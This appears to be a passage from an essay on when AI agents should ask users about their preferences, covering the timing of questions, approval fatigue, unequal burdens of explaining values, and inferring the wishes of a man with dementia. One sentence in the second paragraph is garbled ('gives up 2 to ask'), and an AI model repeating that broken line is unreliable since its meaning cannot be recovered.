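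The right time to ask is harder to judge with more capable agents, because they can work for longer between questions. If an agent asks at the beginning, the user may not yet know the answer, and if it asks after three hours, the user may have gone home. An agent that waits until morning loses a night of work, so it may be better to continue with the parts of the job that do not depend on the answer, or to make a choice the user can easily reverse and tell them about it.

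Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that surveys cost more than tracking clicks, which is one reason companies rely on clicks. People also get tired of questions. Someone who has to approve every step of a task will soon approve the steps without reading them. At that point the answers are no longer 90 per cent reliable, and the machine gives up 2 to ask but learns very little. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the young adults it studied judged their news feeds as a whole, for example by how balanced they were, so a few questions about the whole feed may be more useful than a question about every post.

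The burden of explaining falls more heavily on some people than on others. Li warns that if the quality of alignment depends on communities explaining their values, those with the time and organisation to take part will get better machines. Individuals differ in the same way. A retired lawyer may enjoy explaining how she wants her letters answered, while a man who works two jobs and is writing in his third language may accept whatever the machine suggests.

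Some people cannot say what they want. A man with advanced dementia may try the front door every afternoon without being able to explain why. He may want fresh air or be looking for someone. Dialogue cannot reveal his reason, but his carers have other evidence. His daughter remembers that he used to walk the dog at four o'clock, and a carer can take him round the garden and see whether he settles. A machine that helped to look after him could use the same evidence. It could not be sure that he was thinking of the dog, but leaving him at the door also has drawbacks, and a walk does little harm if the guess is wrong.
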